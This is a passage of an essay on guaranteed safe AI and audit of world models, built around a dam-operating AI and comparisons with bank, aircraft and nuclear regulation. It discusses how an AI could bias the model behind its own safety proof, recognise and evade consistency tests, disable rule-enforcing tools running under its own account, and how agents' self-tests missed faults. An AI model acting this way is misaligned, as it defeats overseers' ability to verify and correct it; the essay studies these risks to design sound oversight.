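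Suppose farmers upstream draw up to 2 units of water a day whenever they choose. A proof that the dam won't flood doesn't need to model their behavior, because the worst case is that they draw nothing. But suppose the level must also never fall below 60, so that the town has enough to drink, and the river carries 3 to 5 units a day before the farmers draw from it. Between 1 and 5 units then reach the reservoir each day. To keep the level under 100 through ten days of 5, the AI must release more than 3 a day. To keep it at 60 or above through ten days of 1, the AI must release at most 3. No fixed daily release meets both requirements, although real farmers would hardly ever behave in the way that rules it out.

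The operators can solve this without learning anything about farmers if the plan responds to the gauge. If the AI releases 5 units on days that start at 80 or above and 1 unit on other days, the level stays between 76 and 84 whatever the farmers do. The proof now depends on the gauge being right every morning, while the fixed plan needed only the first reading to be right. This is a good trade because engineers know much more about gauges than about farmers.

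For rain, the obvious over-approximation allows any inflow up to the physical maximum, but nobody knows what that maximum is. American engineers design dams for the "probable maximum precipitation", defined as the greatest depth of rain physically possible for a given duration, area, place and season. The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) reports that neither physics nor statistics has produced a compelling case for any upper bound on rainfall. US law now directs NOAA, the country's weather and ocean agency, to update the estimates for the changing climate. The dam's model would therefore still depend on somebody's estimate, though a much more cautious one than 5.

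A more cautious estimate costs more. Suppose the gates can release at most 9 units a day, and the model allows an inflow of B, which is more than 9. The level can then rise by B − 9 a day, so a ten-day plan passes only if

starting level + 10(B − 9) < 100.

| Highest inflow the model allows | A safe plan exists if the water starts |
|---|---|
| 10 | below 90 |
| 12 | below 70 |
| 15 | below 40 |
| 18 | below 10 |
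| 20 | never |

The reservoir stands at 80, so no plan passes once B reaches 11. Refusing every plan doesn't keep the dam safe, because the water arrives anyway. The operators need a default action for such days, such as opening the gates fully, but the proof doesn't show that this action is safe, because the action fails in the model too.

The same drawback appears in other fields. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) presents a way to verify controllers that act on camera images. One limitation it lists is that worst-case verification can be too pessimistic even when conditions are mostly well behaved, and so may restrict what the system can do.

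Managers of a real reservoir have measured how much water they give up by following a cautious rule. CW3E's *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment* explains that a fixed "guide curve", based on past weather patterns, dictates how much water to store and release at Lake Mendocino in California. In the water year 2020, when precipitation was about 38% of average, the managers had permission to depart from the curve and use weather forecasts. Jasperse (2022) reports that they ended up with 19% more water in storage than the standard rules would have left. To store that extra water, they had to rely on the forecasts, which the guide curve does not use.

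### Bounds from a model's past errors

The operators can add a margin to a prediction based on its past errors, as a middle option between relying on a precise prediction and assuming the worst case. This is called conformal prediction. Suppose they have the errors of 999 past forecasts of the next day's inflow. They sort the errors by size and take the 990th smallest as the margin. If tomorrow's error comes from the same process as the others, it is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the probability that it exceeds the margin is at most 1%. If the forecast is 4 and the margin is 1.5, the proof has to cover any inflow up to 5.5.

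Over ten days, the chance that some error exceeds the margin could be as high as 10%. To reduce it to 1%, the operators would need a daily chance of 0.1%, which with 999 past errors means using the largest of them as the margin. Reducing the risk further would require more data.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) applies this idea to systems with unknown dynamics. It learns an approximate model, bounds the model's errors, and calculates which states the system could reach within those bounds. It trains the model and the controller together, and the designer can balance stronger probabilistic guarantees against higher reward. The guarantee holds even if the true dynamics aren't smooth, but only if future errors resemble past ones. A flood larger than any on record breaks that condition, and an AI that operates the dam in a new way may also break it.

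### Proving less

The operators can also choose a narrower property to prove. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* lists examples that would be useful soon: computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI hardware that works only in one place or for a limited time, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. For the synthesiser, the theorem would be that no request can make the machine produce a sequence that matches an entry on a list. The proof needs almost no biology, as in Omohundro's proposal, where a biosafety board lists the permitted sequences. The trusted base includes the list, the rule for what counts as a match, and the hardware.

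The same paper describes a much broader version, in which an AI "bioengineering agent" verifies that the risk of harmful applications of any given sequence stays below a conservative bound. Unlike the narrow version, this one needs a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease, which nobody has written down in full.

Omohundro's list of permitted sequences fails safely, because if the board forgets a sequence, the machine only refuses a harmless order. If the list contained forbidden sequences instead, the machine could make any dangerous sequence the board forgot. The drawback of listing permitted sequences is that every new useful sequence has to wait for the board. The reservoir example has the same trade-off, except that the added safety there loses water instead of causing delay.

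Sometimes a property of the whole system is easier to write down than a property of its parts. Nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian in a photograph, but "the car does not hit anyone" has a reasonably clear formal meaning in terms of positions and speeds. Similarly, the dam's specification limits the water level and doesn't mention how the AI forecasts rain.

A narrow property only approximates what people want, so an AI that optimizes hard for it may satisfy it in ways they don't want. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives this as a reason to require highly accurate specifications, at least for AI systems that are good at planning. It also requires specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, so that there is nothing further to optimize. "Keep the water below 100" meets this condition, but "Keep the water as low as possible" does not, and an AI that pursued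 it would flood the town by draining the reservoir.

Narrow properties also tend to depend on fewer assumptions. The paper's self-driving car follows a full set of rules in the conditions its designers expected. Outside those conditions, a backup system maintains a smaller core of rules, using weaker assumptions about the world. The dam could have a core rule that the gates open fully within three days whenever the gauge reads 90 or more. A proof of this rule needs a model of the gauge, the gates and the control software, and it holds in any weather. It doesn't guarantee that the water will stay below 100, because no proof can guarantee that in all weather.

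### A small core that approves each step

A gatekeeper can check the AI's plan one step at a time and stop where the plan goes wrong. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for tasks with hard limits, such as running a household battery or choosing which power stations to switch on. The usual safe method calls a trusted solver at every step, which finds an action within the limits but can take many seconds. An untrusted AI can draft several steps much faster.

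Their system has a trusted verifier, a trusted estimate of future costs, and the solver. The AI proposes a sequence of steps. The verifier simulates them in order and stops at the first one that breaks a limit. Among the steps that remain, the system carries out the longest opening stretch for which

cost of the stretch + estimated cost afterwards ≤ estimated cost now + a small allowance.

Suppose the estimated cost of the remaining period is 100 and the allowance is 4%, so the limit is 104. The first three steps cost 28 and leave an estimated cost of 75, for a total of 103, which is within the limit. Four steps would cost 40 and leave 66, for a total of 106, which is over it. The system therefore carries out three steps and then requests a new draft. If even the first step is over the limit, the system calls the solver.

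The verifier never uses the cost estimate, so an error in the estimate can waste money but can't break a limit. Zhou and colleagues show that if the estimate is never wrong by more than ε, and the allowance is a fraction τ, at most (2 + τ)ε of extra cost can go undetected in each accepted stretch. Each end of the stretch contributes up to ε, and the allowance contributes up to τε because it is a fraction of an uncertain number. This bound is the same for one step or ten, so the possible extra cost per step is smaller in longer stretches.

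Six language models served as the planner for the battery. Without the system, a 12-billion-parameter model broke the limits in 98% of its runs. Inside the system it never broke them, and its costs were 3.2% higher than with the solver deciding every step. The system still skipped two thirds of the solver's work. On a larger task with power stations, an 8-billion-parameter model made the average run 2.96 times as fast as calling the solver at every step, with costs 2.1% higher. The speedup in total time over all 50 runs was about twofold.

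They also wrote an attacker that knew everything about the verifier and the cost estimate and tried to break the limits at every step. It succeeded in every run without the system and in none with it. The system rejected all its proposals and called the solver each time, so the attacker could remove only the speed gain. Another attacker tried to waste money on the power-station task and used up the nominal cost allowance, but broke no limits.

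These results depend on the verifier's model of what each step does. The attackers could propose anything but could not change that model. If the model underestimates the dam's inflow, the verifier will approve unsafe plans. Zhou and colleagues tested the verifier with random errors in its predictions of the next state. It approved no unsafe step, but it became more conservative and called the solver more often. The verifier can tolerate random errors more easily than a bound that is always too low. The method also assumes that the solver can always find a safe action. That assumption fails at the dam if 20 units a day can flow in.

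With such a core, operators don't need to trust the planner, whatever it is, but they still need to trust whoever or whatever wrote the model. If the same AI writes both, the operators have gained very little.

### A project in which AI agents wrote everything

Philipp, whose AI agents write programs that check the answers of automated solvers, applied the same principle to verification software. A human decided what to build and reviewed each specification. AI agents, nearly all of them copies of Claude Opus 5.5, wrote every theory, proof and line of code, and no human reviewed the code or proofs.

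The project addresses a gap in the trusted base of verifiers such as Verus. Verus turns a program and its specification into logical queries, each of which tests whether some case violates the specification. It sends them to the solver Z3 and accepts the program if Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for all of them, meaning that no such case exists. Anyone can check a violating case that a solver finds, but an "unsatisfiable" result comes with nothing to check, and Z3 has had dozens of bugs that produced wrong answers.

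The agents therefore extended Z3 to write a certificate with each "unsatisfiable". Suppose the solver claims that no choice of true or false for x and y meets these four conditions:

1. x is true or y is true.
2. x is true or y is false.
3. x is false or y is true.
4. x is false or y is false.

The certificate has two steps. The first is "x is true, by 1 and 2". To check it, the checker sets x to false. Condition 1 then makes y true, which breaks condition 2. The second is "contradiction, by 3 and 4". With x true, condition 3 makes y true, which breaks condition 4. The certificate names the conditions to use, so the checker never has to search.

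For nearly every certificate format, the agents wrote two checkers. One group wrote the first in the proof assistant Isabelle, with a specification, a proof that the checker accepts only correct certificates, and a program generated from the theory. Another group wrote a faster one in Rust and verified it with Verus, against a copy of the specification that follows the Isabelle version line by line. Wherever both checkers run, a false certificate gets through only if both wrongly accept it. However, the second group could read the first group's theories, and all the agents came from one model family. Philipp accepts that having two checkers does nothing to prevent the same error from appearing in both specifications, and suggests using a different model family to write one checker in each pair.

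The system freezes a specification once it has passed review by the human and by the agents that look for counterexamples. The software then rejects changes to the specification from the agents that write code against it. If one of these agents finds the specification unworkable, it can report the conflict with evidence. Philipp notes that a frozen specification can still be wrong.

### Certified answers and failed reviews

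Verus relies on Z3 to verify the fast checkers, so the project would have depended on the solver it set out to avoid trusting. The agents therefore ran the checkers on every answer Z3 gave during that verification. They certified all 3,726 queries. Two checkers agreed on 3,710, and the other 16 went through a separate chain with only one checker. The whole run took about 22 minutes on a laptop, roughly as long as Verus itself needed.

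About 95% of those queries came from the project's own three checkers and the rest from 17 small example programs, also from the project. So the result shows that the method covers the code it was designed for, as Philipp says, but not how well it would cover other people's software.

A certificate shows that Z3's result for a query is correct, but Verus could still have generated the wrong query. The agents wrote a formal account of the last stage of Verus's translation, and a validator that recomputes each query from Verus's records and compares the result with the query Verus generated. The account went through six reviews before the project froze it, each by an agent working in a separate session without seeing the others' output, and four of the reviews failed it. The validator had reported full success in every round. In one round a reviewer produced a false query that the system reported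 as both validated and certified, because two trusted components read the same text differently.

Four failures in six reviews suggest that more faults could remain, and two clean reviews by similar models are weak evidence that none do. The project also relies on a standing test that compares how the two components read the same text. It has found no disagreement on two million random or altered inputs.

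Agents' tests of their own work missed problems elsewhere too. The project trusts a program that reads queries about binary arithmetic, and there is no second version to check it against. When a reviewer deliberately made 18 changes to the program, the agents' tests missed 15 of them. Three of those 15 would have made the program misread a query in a way that could lead to a false result. The agents then added 101 tests, which catch all 18 changes. Philipp concludes that only checks the agents cannot influence count as evidence. His data can't show whether the faults were honest mistakes or attempts to pass the checks, and his design does not depend on which they were.

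### What the planted defects showed

Philipp tested his safeguards by planting defects of the kind an AI might use to get a false claim accepted. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate. The tools that enforce the project's rules, such as the ban on editing frozen specifications, had six gaps. The same agents had written these tools as ordinary code, without proofs. After repairs, the tools stopped every planted defect, but the agents could see the list of defects when they made the repairs.

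The tools still run under the agents' own account, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed. Philipp leaves moving them out of the agents' reach to later work. Anyone who uses a frozen world model for a more dangerous system should move the tools first, because a freeze that the AI can undo protects only against careless agents.

A defect that the specification permits would pass every mechanical check. Philipp didn't build a checker with such a defect, but argued from the specification's requirements that one is possible. For one certificate format, the specification requires little more than that whatever the checker accepts is correct, so a checker could satisfy it and still do things its users would object to. The dam's specification has the same weakness, since it leaves out the town downstream. Only someone who reads the specification and thinks of what is missing will notice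 the gap.

### How much trust remains

Every result in the project comes with what Philipp calls a trust manifest, a list of what the user still has to trust and why. A tool compares the list with the shortcuts it finds in the code and raises an error if they differ. The list includes Isabelle's kernel, several compilers, the programs that read the input, the early stages of Verus, and the specifications. It no longer includes Z3's answers to the certified queries or the agents' own tests and reports.

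Some of these items have known faults. The version of Verus in the project has three bugs that can lead it to accept a false statement. They affect a stage before the certified one, so the certificates would not reveal them. According to Philipp, the bugs don't undermine the project's guarantee, because every certificate the project accepts also passes a checker that does not run on Verus.

The project's figures show how much smaller the remainder is:

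| | Lines |
|---|---|
| Isabelle theories and proofs that the agents wrote | 44,653 |
| Rust code and proofs in the three fast checkers | 87,245 |
| Specifications for a human to review | 2,546 |
| Line-by-line copies of them for Verus, also for review | 2,538 |
| Trusted code that no human reviewed | 9,815 |

The human has to read 5,084 lines instead of about 132,000, or one in 26. At 100 lines an hour, that takes about six working days instead of eight months. If we also count the trusted code that no human read, about a ninth of what the agents wrote must still be trusted. Neither fraction includes the Isabelle kernel, the compilers or Verus, which the project used as they were.

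Philipp concludes that "zero trust moves trust; it does not remove it". Trust moved from the solvers and 132,000 lines of generated text to a few thousand lines that a person can read, which is a large improvement. But an error in one of those lines now affects everything that depends on it.

Unlike a river model, his specifications describe mathematical and programming concepts that already had exact definitions, so the agents could also test them against existing software. For one format, the agents used the specification to compute the answers to 958 small logic programs, and all of them matched an established solver's. The reviews still found mistakes in the published standard that the specifications followed. One formula has a misplaced parenthesis, and one passage, read literally, gives different results from Z3 on 12,867 inputs.

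The dam's operators have no established solver for rivers, but they could copy the arrangement. They could freeze the line that limits the inflow to 5 units a day on a computer the planning AI can't reach, and require the AI to report any evidence against it. A hydrologist would then decide whether to change the number. That line would come first in the list of what still has to be trusted, along with her name and her reasons for believing it.

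## What happens when regulators rely on models written by the firms they regulate

Suppose a regulator lets the company operating the dam keep the reservoir as full as it likes if the company can prove, from its own model of the river, that the water will stay below 100. A lower inflow bound in the model lets the company store more water and sell more electricity. The company therefore profits from a low bound and also sets the bound itself, like an AI that writes the model behind its own proof. Regulators of banks, aircraft and nuclear power stations have worked with company-written models for decades.

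Advocates of guaranteed safe AI see regulated industries as a precedent. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that developers in other safety-critical industries must state all the assumptions they need to show that their systems meet society's risk limits, and that the regulator and the public can then challenge those assumptions. The paper proposes the same requirement for developers of sufficiently risky AI systems, and argues that the public can't have a say if firms specify and test their systems in secret. But a challenge also requires somebody who sees the assumptions, knows enough to doubt them and has the power to reject them. Bank supervisors found this hard even with a large staff.

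### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank has to finance part of its lending with capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Under the older international rules, a bank needed 8 euros of capital for every 100 it lent to a company, whether the company was strong or weak. In 2007, Germany introduced new rules, called Basel II, that let a bank with a certified risk-management system estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. A formula turned this estimate into a capital requirement. The rules had the sensible aim of requiring more capital for risky loans than for safe ones, but they also gave a bank that wanted to hold less capital a reason to make its estimates low.

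Supervisors examined each model and delayed approval until they were comfortable with it. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters between them.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the results using the German central bank's register of loans of at least 1.5 million euros. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their sample used their own models. Supervisors approved those models one portfolio at a time, so the capital a bank had to hold depended on its own estimates for some loans but not for others whose models were still waiting for approval. The bank estimated the chance of default for both kinds.

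The comparison was unusually good because two banks might lend to the same company in the same year. Their estimates would then describe the same event, since a default on one loan generally counts as a default on all. Estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not, which reduced the requirements by 12.5% to 17.5%. The gap remained when the researchers allowed for differences between banks in each year.

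Banks estimated an average default probability of 1.8% for loans where the estimate affected how much capital they had to hold, and 2.6% for loans where it didn't, but the loans with the lower estimates defaulted more often. The banks also charged those borrowers more interest, 8.8% compared with 7.9%, which suggests that someone at the banks knew about the risk.

Behn and colleagues then split the 237,985 loans whose estimates counted into four equal groups.

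| Reported chance of default | Actual defaults as a multiple of reported | Capital per 100 euros lent, from reported risk | Capital per 100 euros lent, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

In the first group, the banks reported an average chance of default of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another 34.7 billion euros of capital, or 76% more. About 70% of that shortfall came from the first group.

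The capital formula is steepest for the safest loans, so lowering a risk estimate slightly saves the most capital on those loans, and their estimates were the furthest from the truth. Banks with less capital to spare reported lower risk for the same borrower, as did banks that depended more on lending for their income. Capital also matched losses less well under a version of the rules that let banks estimate the size of their losses as well as the chance of default. The larger of these banks understated risk less, which goes against the simplest explanation, that clever banks were outwitting their supervisors.

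American data show a similar pattern. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, studied syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, especially on large, risky and opaque loans, and their estimates explained loan prices less well. In an earlier version, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, the difference in estimated default probability reached one percentage point across a portfolio.

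A regulator can easily make the same comparison. If five companies run dams on one river and four of them put the highest inflow at 7 units a day, the regulator should ask the fifth why it wrote 5. But every company gains from a low number, so they may all write 5. The German banks that used their own models were too optimistic as a group, and the regulator could see this only by counting defaults.

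### How the estimates got past approval

Behn and colleagues found no significant cut in the estimates on existing loans when those estimates began to affect capital, and they note that a systematic cut would have attracted the supervisors' attention. But the estimates on loans made in the 12 months after the reform understated defaults by more than the estimates on loans made in the 12 months before it. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 percentage point in 2010.

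Banks couldn't alter an approved model without permission, but people still had to supply its inputs. Some inputs, such as the quality of a company's management, required judgment. A loan officer who had heard that the finance director was about to resign could leave that out without changing the model. Behn and colleagues think this is a likely explanation, though their data don't show individual decisions and they acknowledge that other explanations are possible.

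For the dam, this means the regulator has to freeze more than the model. Suppose the hydrologists have approved a program that calculates the inflow bound from rain gauges upstream. If the AI decides which gauges count as reliable, it can drop the two wettest ones and get a bound of 5 without changing the program. The regulator would also have to freeze the rule for choosing gauges and keep the raw readings.

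The unapproved loans also suggest a test, because the same banks estimated the same kind of number less optimistically when it had no effect on their capital. The dam's operators could ask the AI for the highest likely inflow twice, once where the answer decides whether its plan passes and once for an unrelated purpose, such as sizing a boat ramp. An answer of 5 in the first setting and 7 in the second would be good evidence of bias. Matching answers would be weaker evidence of honesty, because an AI that worked out why they were asking could give 5 both times. The interest rates suggest a second test, which the AI might find harder to fake. If its model limits the inflow to 5 but it schedules spillway repairs as though 7 could arrive, the operators should trust the 7.

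### A risk figure that fell by half

Banks also model the risk of their trading, usually as value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as 5%. In January 2012 the Chief Investment Office at JPMorgan Chase, which invested the bank's spare deposits, was exceeding its limit on this figure because of a large position in credit derivatives. The bank approved a new model that the office itself had developed, and the reported figure fell by about half. In May the bank went back to the old model, which raised the reported average for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The trades eventually lost about $6 billion.

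The bank's own investigation, published in January 2013, found that the new model ran on a series of spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate goes from 100 to 110, the change is 10 and the average is 105, so the right answer is 9.5%, but dividing by 210 gives 4.8%. The mistake halves every movement, which makes the market look half as volatile as it is. The investigation found several other problems, so this error may not explain the whole fall.

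Anyone with access to the spreadsheet and an hour or so to read it could have found the error without knowing any derivatives theory. A regulator that receives only the daily figure can't check for such errors. Regulators should therefore have the right to see the code as well as its results, although they may not have time to read it.

The timing was also informative, because the new model arrived just when its authors needed a lower number. A simple precaution is to run the old and new models side by side for some months and ask for an explanation of any large difference in their results. If the AI replaces its river model while the old one is blocking its plans, the dam's operators should at least keep the old one running.

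### Comparing predictions with losses

Since 1996, international rules have required banks to compare their value-at-risk figures with actual results. For this test, value-at-risk is the loss a bank expects to exceed on 1% of days. If the model is correct, about 2.5 of every 250 trading days should bring a larger loss. These days are called exceptions. Up to four carry no penalty. From five upwards the bank needs progressively more capital, and at ten or more the supervisor presumes the model is flawed.

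This works well against large errors and poorly against moderate ones. If losses in fact exceed the reported figure on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, and the days are independent, the chance of four exceptions or fewer is

Σ C(250, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(250 − k), for k from 0 to 4,

which is about 44%. A correct model passes 89% of the time. A regulator could require three clean years in a row, which the faulty model would manage only about 8% of the time, but it would have to wait three years and would sometimes accuse an honest bank.

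Catching an understated risk figure isn't enough if the penalty is too small. *Banks Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) examines whether the rules get banks to reveal their true market risk, since a bank can weigh lower capital now against a penalty later. Under the 1996 formula, capital was the average value at risk times a multiplier, which started at 3 and rose to 4 with ten or more exceptions. If the true figure is 100, an honest bank holds 300. A bank that reports 50 holds 150 at first and 200 at the highest multiplier, which is still a third less than the honest bank. By this arithmetic, any bank that reported less than three quarters of its true risk came out ahead, so the deterrent had to be the supervisor's power to withdraw approval of the model.

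Outcomes give much better evidence for loans. For 1,000 independent loans of the safest kind in the German data, the reported default probability of 0.06% implies 0.6 defaults a year, while the actual rate of 0.53% implies 5.3. If the reported figure were right, the chance of five or more defaults in a year would be about 0.04%. Defaults come in waves, so a bank could blame one bad year on a recession, but Behn and colleagues found the same bias in every year to 2012, through a downturn and a recovery. The German central bank already had the data needed to show this, but someone had to compare the reported and actual rates and be willing to act on the result.

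Regulators can copy this for AI only where an AI makes many decisions whose results are soon known, which rules out cases like once-in-a-century floods.

### Limits on how far a model can lower the requirement

Later rules set a floor on the models' results. According to Credit Benchmark, a company that sells credit-risk data, the risk weights from a bank's model can't fall below 72.5% of what a simpler standard method gives. The floor limits how much a bank can gain from a biased model, even if no one detects the bias.

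The German figures give a rough idea of how much this would help. The standard method required 8 euros per 100 lent for the unsecured corporate loans in those data, so the floor would be 5.8. For the loans with the lowest reported risk, that would raise the requirement from 1.9 to 5.8, close to the 6.1 justified by actual defaults. It would close about half the gap in the second group and change nothing in the other two, where the reported figures were too low but already above 5.8.

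The international rule is weaker because it applies the floor to a bank's total. A bank with equal amounts in the first and fourth groups would report an average requirement of 7.7, well above the floor, while actual defaults implied a requirement of 10.2. A floor therefore prevents the worst cases but still allows a good deal of ordinary optimism.

A floor also brings back some of the crudeness that the models were meant to remove. Once a bank is at the floor, a slightly riskier loan pays more interest than a safer one but needs no more capital. Behn and colleagues cite Glaeser and Shleifer's argument that a coarse rule can work better than a sophisticated one that is hard to enforce. The US Federal Reserve seems to have reached a similar view about some risks, since in 2023 it proposed that large banks stop using their own models for credit and operational risk.

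For the dam, the regulator might have a standard rule, older than the AI, that says to plan for an inflow of 9 units a day. A floor of 72.5% would then require every plan to assume at least about 6.5, even if the AI's model gives a lower figure. Under that assumption, releasing 4 a day would bring the water to 105, and the plan would fail. Releasing 5 would bring it to 95, and the plan would pass, although a true inflow of 7 would bring the water to 100 on day 10. The floor reduces the damage from a false bound but doesn't remove it, and it needs a standard rule from somebody with no stake in the answer, which nobody has for an AI system that runs a laboratory.

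### The pilots in Boeing's hazard assessment

Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX relied on a doubtful assumption about pilots. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, based on the reading of a single external sensor. Boeing assumed that if MCAS switched on by mistake, the pilots would notice the nose going down and correct it within seconds, and it rated the hazard accordingly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

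The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and is independent of the FAA, reviewed the assessment in 2019. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by making MCAS move the nose down, but it had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause this. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude, so the crews had to sort out several emergencies at once. The pilots' reaction time in the simulator therefore did not apply to the accidents.

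A congressional investigation found in 2020 that Boeing also had contrary evidence. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and Boeing's engineers had classed the result as catastrophic, but the company did not tell the FAA. The FAA could not have discovered this by comparing the written assessment with its own guidance. It needed either a right to see Boeing's test records or simulator trials of its own.

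Over-approximation would have helped too. If the assessment had allowed for pilots responding slowly or not at all, it would have shown that a single broken sensor could bring down the aircraft, and Boeing would have had to change the design. After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and stopped it from repeating its command indefinitely. The cautious model would have required an extra sensor reading, a small sacrifice compared with the water a dam can lose because of a cautious model.

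In December 2020, Congress barred the FAA from delegating decisions about critical design features until the agency itself has reviewed and validated the assumptions about how people will behave. This addresses the flaw in the 737 MAX assessment, which was in its assumptions rather than its calculations.

### Nuclear power and a regulator with its own models

US nuclear plant operators model how a reactor core could be damaged. They start from events such as a power cut, list the safety systems that would have to work, and combine the failure rates into a yearly probability of core damage. Engineers from outside the plant review the model against an industry standard. Many reviewers work for other operators or industry contractors, so they know the subject well and share some of the plant's interests.

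The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also keeps its own risk model for every operating plant, so it can dispute a company's risk estimate without relying on the company's model. If a pump turns out to have been broken for three weeks, the commission's analysts can use their model to calculate how much that raised the risk. If the company calculates a lower figure, the two sides can compare assumptions, and the company can argue its case before the commission decides how serious the finding is.

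The commission's models are not fully independent. Its analysts check them against the companies' models and use plant information that the companies supply. Agreement between the commission's models and the companies' is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The commission's models still help when a company's model is biased in one direction, because the company can't change them.

Outcomes are much less useful for checking models of nuclear risk than for checking banks' models. If the chance of core damage were 1 in 10,000 a year for each reactor, 100 reactors would have one such accident in a century on average. If the true risk were three times higher, they would have one in about 33 years, and ten years without an accident would be unsurprising in either case. The regulator therefore studies lesser events, such as a failed pump, that would have led to core damage if other things had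 also gone wrong. These events provide data for testing parts of the model, such as its estimate of how often pumps fail.

The dam's regulator could do the same by keeping its own short model and testing it against ordinary storms and stuck gates. Its staff would need to know enough hydrology to maintain the model in years when nothing happens, and a regulator under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to let that expertise lapse.

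### Where an AI author differs from a company

German supervisors had so many models waiting for examination that they had to stagger approvals, even though banks had taken years to build those models. An AI can write a river model in minutes, and another if the first fails, so a regulator that agrees to review every version will either approve them without reading them or delay the dam. The regulator could instead limit the number of submissions or charge for them, which would also discourage repeated attempts.

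Penalties don't transfer well to AI either. JPMorgan paid regulators about $920 million over its 2012 losses, and Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the FAA. A company that expects such penalties has a reason to check its own models. An AI has no money or career to lose. Governments can fine the company that built or deployed it, which is useful if that company could have found the fault. If the AI deceived the company too, the fine punishes one of the deceived, though it may persuade other companies to check more carefully.

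Liability has a limit even for companies. The owners of a dam can lose only what they have invested in it, and a flood that destroys a town may cost far more. Once the damage exceeds their investment, their losses stop growing, so the threat of a fine is weakest for the worst disasters.

Banks' motives are also well known, so Behn and colleagues could look for bias where a lower estimate saved the most capital, and they found it there. With the dam's AI, people might guess that it was trained to generate electricity and check the numbers that limit storage. But if it has an aim they haven't thought of, they won't know which numbers to check, and the bias may be in the part of the model they think it has the least reason to distort.

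One advantage of AI authors is that the dam's regulator, with access to a copy of the AI, can repeat the boat-ramp test as often as it likes, whereas nobody can rerun a bank's risk department a thousand times with different capital rules to see how its estimates change. However, keeping the AI from recognising the test gets harder as the AI gets more capable.

### Whether AI audit rules reach the model

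An outside auditor may confirm that a developer followed its published safety procedure, or go further and test the AI itself or ask whether the premises of the developer's safety argument are true. An audit of the procedure would have found that Boeing had completed its assessment, and only an audit of the premises would have caught the assumption about the pilots.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, mostly regulates procedure. It requires large developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also publish summaries of their assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that breaks its own framework or makes materially false statements about these risks can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This creates some liability that an unwritten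 promise would not. But the developer writes the framework, so a regulator who checks the company's conduct against it is using a standard the company set for itself.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further towards the substance. Providers of the riskiest general-purpose models must evaluate them and assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to it, including its source code. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. If a developer used a formal world model to argue that its system was safe, these powers would presumably let the Commission request the world model and have experts test it. But the Act doesn't require developers to produce a world model, and it sets no minimum standard for the assumptions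 in one.

Neither law requires the regulator to do what Congress asked of the FAA in 2020, which was to validate the risky assumptions itself before relying on the company's finding. A short rule could require this for an AI-run dam. The company could submit any model and any proof, but could not start the AI until the regulator's own hydrologists had reviewed the inflow figure, the choice of gauges and the evidence for both.

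## Whether a formal model is easier to audit than an AI's judgment

The hydrologists could instead spend the same hours reviewing the release plan the AI proposes each morning, without reading its model. They would approve or reject each plan themselves, as a senior engineer supervises a junior one. If reading the model is no easier than reviewing the plans, the proof adds work without adding much safety.

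A fair comparison between auditing a formal model and auditing an AI's judgment uses the same reviewers, the same hours and the same consequences for a mistake. To audit the model, reviewers read the world model and the safety specification once, and the verifier then accepts or blocks each plan. To audit the AI's judgment, they read every plan, with any reasons the AI offers, and accept or block it themselves. The better method lets fewer harmful plans through while blocking about as many good ones as the other. Researchers have measured how well people read formal statements, but the experiments described below had no second group judging decisions, so they test only one side of the comparison.

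### What the chess argument compares

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a readable model of the world may be much easier to make than a readable AI that performs well. It gives two comparisons. The rules of chess are less complex than a good player's method of choosing moves, and the axioms of Euclid's geometry are much easier to write down than a program that is good at proving theorems from them. Dalrymple and co-authors say that whether this is true of world models is an empirical question, to be settled separately for each domain.

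The argument is aimed at one rival approach, which is to extract a readable policy from the AI and prove that policy safe. It is strong against that approach, since nobody can read the network inside a champion chess program. But someone who judges single decisions doesn't have to read the policy either. A club player can see at once that a move gives away the queen, though not that a quiet move will lose the game twenty moves later.

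The rules of chess are also short because they don't predict the opponent. They allow every legal reply, which makes them easy to audit but very hard to prove things about. Computers have worked out the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces on the board, yet nobody has proved whether White can force a win from the start. A short world model that lets people do anything has the same drawback. For example, no fixed daily release from the dam could allow for whatever amount of water the farmers upstream might draw.

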